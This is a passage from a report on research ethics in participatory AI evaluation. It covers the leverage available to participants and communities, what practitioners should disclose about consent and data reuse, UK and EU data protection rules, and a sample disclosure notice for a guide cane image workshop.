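|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise of payment or action | Whoever signed it | Yes, for the disability organisations' funding | Negotiation and legal advice |
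| Adapted open licence | Conditions on the use of data | The copyright holder | Three organisations wrote one; no enforcement reported | Drafting, watching for misuse and possible legal fees |
| Data on a community's own platform | The power to refuse access | The community organisation | Yes, Te Hiku Media | Running the platform and vetting requests |
| Benefit-sharing licence | A claim on some users for money or help | The dataset's owner | Yes, on a few African datasets | Setting terms and dealing with each user |
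| Participation Ledger | Records, vouchers and credits | The adopting organisation or a public buyer | No | Keeping records and acting as steward |
| MonitrLLM | Independent evidence | Nobody can use it to compel a change | A two-week pilot run by researchers | Submitting reports, running a server and analysing results |
| Data trust or cooperative | Collective control over data | The trustee or members | Not in these evaluation projects | Setting up and governing an institution |
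| Shared authorship | Public credit | The research team and publisher | Yes, including World Wide Dishes | Reviewing drafts and giving up anonymity |

Most of these arrangements would take more effort than they are worth for someone who attends a single workshop. It would make no sense, for example, to set up a trust for one rubric. An organisation that spends months assembling photographs has much more to protect, and it has more bargaining power while it still controls access to them.

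The people who wrote the cane rubric could get a modest but firm return from a contract with the researchers alone. The researchers could promise to pay an organisation of blind people to rerun the rubric every year and publish the results, with sighted scorers where necessary. At a minute per picture, 50 pictures would take less than an hour to score, though somebody would also have to generate them and write up the findings. The organisation could then find out whether the pictures were improving without needing any developer's permission.

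## What should practitioners tell participants?

Someone who signs up for an hour-long workshop has to rely on what the researchers choose to tell her, whereas an organisation negotiating a contract can insist on knowing what a company plans to do. Johnson and colleagues urge practitioners to be open with participants but don't specify what to disclose or when. Data protection law and professional guidance supply much of that detail. None of these sources specifically requires practitioners to disclose whether a developer has agreed to act on the results, which is probably what many participants would most like to know.

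### Which duties are law?

In Britain, an organisation must decide why it is collecting personal information, tell people the reason, and tell them again before using the information for a new purpose. *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the national data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains these rules. They apply whether or not a study goes through ethics review.

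However, they cover only personal information. A recording of a blind participant's voice counts, and information about her sight is health data, which has extra protection. A checklist that identifies nobody probably doesn't count. A company may therefore have to explain what it will do with the recording but be free to use her advice about cane handles however it likes.

McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, adapts the ethics of psychology experiments to AI. McKee works at Google DeepMind, so he is writing about his own industry. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) is for commercial teams that consult the public. Experts from universities, civil society and large technology companies helped write it, and it is voluntary. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, makes proposals based on his work with community groups in Montreal.

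| When | What to tell participants | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Why the organisation wants personal information and how it will use it | ICO | UK law |
| Before | Activities, risks, benefits and pay; how to withdraw, and when it will be too late | McKee | Professional guidance; the US consent rule requires much of this for the research it covers |
| Before | How organisers will use feedback, and what participants can and can't influence | Partnership on AI | Voluntary guidance |
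| Before | How researchers will use the finished measure, and which benefits to expect | Johnson and colleagues | Proposal |
| Before | Which uses the organisers rule out | Mushkani | Proposal |
| During | Any new purpose for personal information | ICO | UK law, with exceptions |
| During | Changes to the project or the product | Partnership on AI | Voluntary guidance |
| Afterwards | What organisers learned, what they will use and what they won't | Partnership on AI | Voluntary guidance |
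| Afterwards | The results, in a form participants can follow | Mushkani | Proposal |

### Company evaluations and ethics review

An ethics board can catch a misleading consent form before any participant sees it. Johnson and colleagues sent their recruitment material and consent form to their institution's board, which approved them. Other companies may not have to seek this approval. US rules, for example, may not cover a workshop that a company runs only to fix its own product. One practitioner interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) said many AI projects "do not require consent because it's this new space".

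Some companies have set up their own review boards, including Microsoft Research in 2013 and Google DeepMind in 2019. McKee argues that reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome, a standard that a company's own employees may struggle to meet. An in-house board is still better than none because it requires someone outside the project to read the form.

McKee also used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected data from people, about 26% reported an independent ethics review, 18% reported consent and 25% reported payment. At NeurIPS, 44% of such papers reported consent, compared with 3% at AAAI. These figures are better evidence of poor reporting than of poor conduct, because some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it and the language model may have missed some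 mentions.

Data protection law applies to companies too, but it gives researchers some leeway. According to Privacy Laws & Business (2026), a UK definition that took effect in February 2026 covers any research "that can reasonably be described as scientific", including commercial work. A new exception also lets researchers reuse data without telling people if contacting them would take disproportionate effort.

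It is not yet clear how far companies can use this leeway. ICO (2026) consulted until May on draft guidance that includes four criteria for scientific research: a scientific objective, a scientific method, uncertainty, and results that apply beyond the project. A workshop meant only to adjust one product might fail the last criterion, while a published study of cane pictures has a much stronger case for counting as research. Even if the study counts, a team with email addresses for ten participants would struggle to argue that writing to them was too much effort.

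### Before anyone agrees

A team needs to settle its plans before it can explain them to participants. Partnership on AI advises companies to discuss the purpose internally and limit what they may do with the findings before they recruit anyone. They should also decide what participants can and can't influence. In its advice on testing general-purpose models for risks, Partnership on AI recommends that recruitment materials explain how organisers will use people's feedback. This seems sensible for any workshop, because someone who learns this only after arranging for a friend to join her may find it awkward to back out.

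Participants should know what the project will produce, who will own each output and who may use it. A workshop about canes could produce recordings, notes, a checklist and perhaps a trained scorer. The company might keep the recordings private but publish the checklist for anyone to use, so a single sentence about "your data" would be misleading.

Partnership on AI recommends release forms that list specific uses of participants' data, rather than general forms that let a company use it however it likes. Researchers in a UK government department used much broader wording for *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems about their identity. They told participants in the consent notice that the data might appear in publications or reports for "internal or external organisations", which covers almost any organisation. This may have done little harm in a study of hypothetical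 conversations. But a blind participant in a company's study couldn't tell from similar wording whether the company would use her answers to train an image generator.

The practitioner should then explain whether a developer has promised to change the model, agreed only to consider the results, or made no commitment. This makes it easier to describe the benefits honestly. Payment is certain if the organiser has set the money aside. A better image generator is possible if a product team has agreed to try the checklist, and unlikely if nobody with access to a model has shown interest. Participants will learn more from a plain account of who has agreed to what than from a percentage chance of improvement.

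Organisers should also tell participants which parts of the exercise are fictional. The made-up media company in the British workshops was a good way to get people talking about the pictures. But unless the facilitator makes clear that the company is imaginary, a participant could go home thinking that a real business wanted her advice. McKee argues that hiding the goals of AI research conflicts with participants' autonomy, and that researchers who have good reason to deceive people should correct the false impression once they have the data.

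Finally, participants need to know which contributions they can't withdraw. A participant can leave a workshop at any time, and the researchers can delete her recording. They will find it harder to remove her influence from a checklist based on ten people's comments, and they can't retrieve a published checklist from everyone who has downloaded it. McKee advises researchers to explain in the consent form when they will no longer be able to identify and remove a person's data.

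The law can also limit deletion. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explains that EU law lets researchers with proper safeguards refuse a request if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously damage it. Deleting one recording out of ten would rarely do that after the checklist was finished.

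### When plans change

Suppose a speech-recognition team at the same company wants to train a model on the workshop recordings. Whether the team must ask participants first depends partly on the company's legal basis for collecting the recordings.

If the company's legal basis for collecting the recordings was consent, UK law usually requires new consent to use them for a new purpose. Under another basis, the company may be able to reuse them for research or for a purpose compatible with the original one. To decide whether a purpose is compatible, it would have to consider what participants would reasonably expect, how sensitive the recordings are and how the new use could affect the people in them. The Information Commissioner's Office gives the example of a doctor who passes a patient list to a spouse's travel agency so that it can offer holidays to recovering patients. That use is incompatible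 because the patients gave their details for medical care.

Practitioners should explain what rights participants have over their recordings. Participants may not know which rules apply, and they can't reliably tell from having ticked "I agree". They may have agreed to take part in a study while the company relies on a legal basis other than consent, such as its legitimate interests, to handle their data.

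A change from testing to training is harder to recognise as a new purpose than the speech team's request, because the people and pictures stay the same. If the product team rewarded its image generator for meeting the checklist, the checklist would help to build a product as well as assess one. Data protection law may not apply, since the checklist names nobody. Partnership on AI's guidance does apply, because it advises companies to explain changes quickly and to stop other teams from using participants' contributions for new purposes without their informed consent. Some practitioners interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* already reconfirm consent after working with participants.

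### Reporting back

The clearest advice on reporting back comes from Partnership on AI, which asks organisers to tell participants what they learned, what they will and won't use, and how other teams might use it. McKee also writes that researchers are accountable to participants and should explain the outcomes to them, but he gives no specific step for doing this. His detailed guidelines for the period after a study cover what researchers should publish, such as how they recruited people and what they paid.

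Participants would also need to know why their input was left out. The notetaker rubric, for example, doesn't reflect the blind participants' preference for braille keyboards. A participant who received only the rubric might think the researchers had forgotten what she said. With an explanation, she could accept the decision or argue with it.

If a developer changes a model, the report to participants should include the less flattering results. In Mushkani's work with 30 community organisations, he adjusted an image generator to fit residents' preferences for public spaces. Residents then made 2,100 comparisons between pictures from the original and adjusted models. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Participants should be told both that people chose the adjusted model more than twice as often as the original and that they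 had no preference in 52% of the comparisons.

Product decisions can take a long time. Johnson and colleagues ran their last workshop in April 2025 and published in June 2026, and any company that wanted to use the rubric would need longer. Organisers should choose a date for reporting back to participants, pay for the staff time to do it, and ask permission to keep participants' contact details until then. If the product team hasn't decided by that date, organisers can tell participants that.

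### A disclosure for a guide cane workshop

The following notice is for an imaginary workshop run by a company's research team. Its product team has made no commitment.

> We are researchers at a company that makes an image generator. We would like to pay you to spend an hour telling us which pictures of guide canes look right, which look wrong, and why. You may find some of the pictures annoying or upsetting, and you can skip any of them. You will get £75, even if you leave early, and a copy of the checklist we make from people's answers for scoring pictures. Our company will own the checklist and publish it for anyone to use for free, including other companies, and you will not be able to control how they use it. The team that runs our image generator has not agreed to use the checklist, though it may later, so you should not expect our pictures to improve because you took part. We will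 record the session. Only the research team will hear the recording, and we will ask you before using it for anything else, including training AI. You can ask us to delete it at any time. You can also ask us to leave your comments out of the checklist until 30 April, but after that we will have combined everyone's comments and will not be able to separate yours. On 31 October we will email you to tell you whether the image generator team has used the checklist, which parts it rejected, and any reasons it has given us. If it has not decided, we will tell you that too.

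This is about 250 words, which a facilitator could read aloud in under two minutes. The company would also need to give participants a contact name and a fuller privacy notice.

Suppose the invitation had instead offered the same £75 for helping to "make AI more inclusive". The researchers might sincerely hope to do that, and the invitation might contain nothing false, but a participant would probably come away with very different beliefs.

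| Question | Likely belief after the vague promise | Likely belief after the full notice |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone agreed to fix the pictures? | Yes, because the company is running the project | No, though the product team may decide to later |
| What will I get out of it? | £75 and better pictures of canes | £75 and a copy of the checklist |
| Who can use my advice? | This company, to make its AI more inclusive | Anyone, for any purpose |
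| Can I change my mind afterwards? | Presumably | Yes for the recording; only until 30 April for the checklist |
| Will I find out what happened? | Perhaps, if the pictures improve | Yes, on 31 October |

These are guesses about how people would read the two versions. A team could test its own wording by asking a few people to say in their own words what they expect to happen after the workshop. If they describe a better image generator, the team would need to rewrite the notice.

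### Objections to telling participants this much

**Nobody knows how people will use the results.** *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consent to AI training can't be fully informed when even a system's designers can't predict what it will produce. In its example, a writer agrees to let her work be used in training but can't know how her style might appear in later AI-generated text.

The argument is convincing for training data, but weaker for a checklist of canes, because the checklist's first uses are easy to foresee. Practitioners can separate the uses they have planned from those they have ruled out and those they can't predict. The EDPB's draft would let researchers ask for broad consent to an area of research, with extra safeguards, return for separate consent as each project becomes clear, or combine the two. Returning for consent works well for recordings that the company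 still holds, but does little for a published checklist, so practitioners should tell participants before they agree that strangers may use it in ways nobody expects.

Participants need to know whether they can count on the company to act on the results. They don't need to know about release dates or new features, which the company may have good reason to keep confidential. Partnership on AI advises teams to ask their leaders in advance what they may share. If the leaders won't allow any discussion of product plans, researchers can still tell participants that they can't promise the company will use the results.

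McKee warns that the legal language in confidentiality agreements may frighten participants out of reporting real risks, even when the agreements allow it. Partnership on AI suggests negotiating confidentiality requirements to suit participants. For a workshop that shows people pictures of canes and reveals no company secrets, the simplest solution is not to ask for an agreement.

Practitioners should put the important facts in a short notice and link to the rest, as the World Wide Dishes organisers did, because people often don't read long forms. A practitioner who mentions the lack of a commitment only on page nine has barely disclosed it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which paid Americans $2.50 for a survey of roughly ten minutes about principles for AI, told participants in two sentences that they would get no direct benefit and that nobody would use their data for future research. A short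 notice can still leave out important details. The one for *RealityTest* gave only a vague description of who might use the data.

Telling participants that their work might change nothing will probably put some of them off. The ICO suggests that people are more willing to share information when they can see what an organisation will do with it, but doesn't cite evidence there. Even if that's true, people may react differently when they learn that their contribution might have no effect.

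Losing volunteers can damage a study as well as delay it. If the people who cared most about better pictures stayed away, the checklist might reflect the views of those who mainly wanted the payment. But otherwise the organisers would have benefited from time those people gave because of a false belief. Organisers who can't recruit enough people honestly can offer more money, ask for less time or persuade the product team to make a commitment. Any of these would also benefit the people who came anyway.

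Disclosure alone doesn't make a poor exchange fair. The ICO similarly warns that telling people about a fundamentally unfair use of their personal information doesn't make it lawful. An earlier Partnership on AI paper treats all participation as labour that deserves recognition, and recommends that organisers address the power imbalance between themselves and participants. A company could explain clearly that it will pay 500 rupees for two hours' work, own everything that results and promise nothing further. Someone who needed the money might understand these terms fully and still accept. To treat her fairly, the company would have to pay her more or give her some control over the results.
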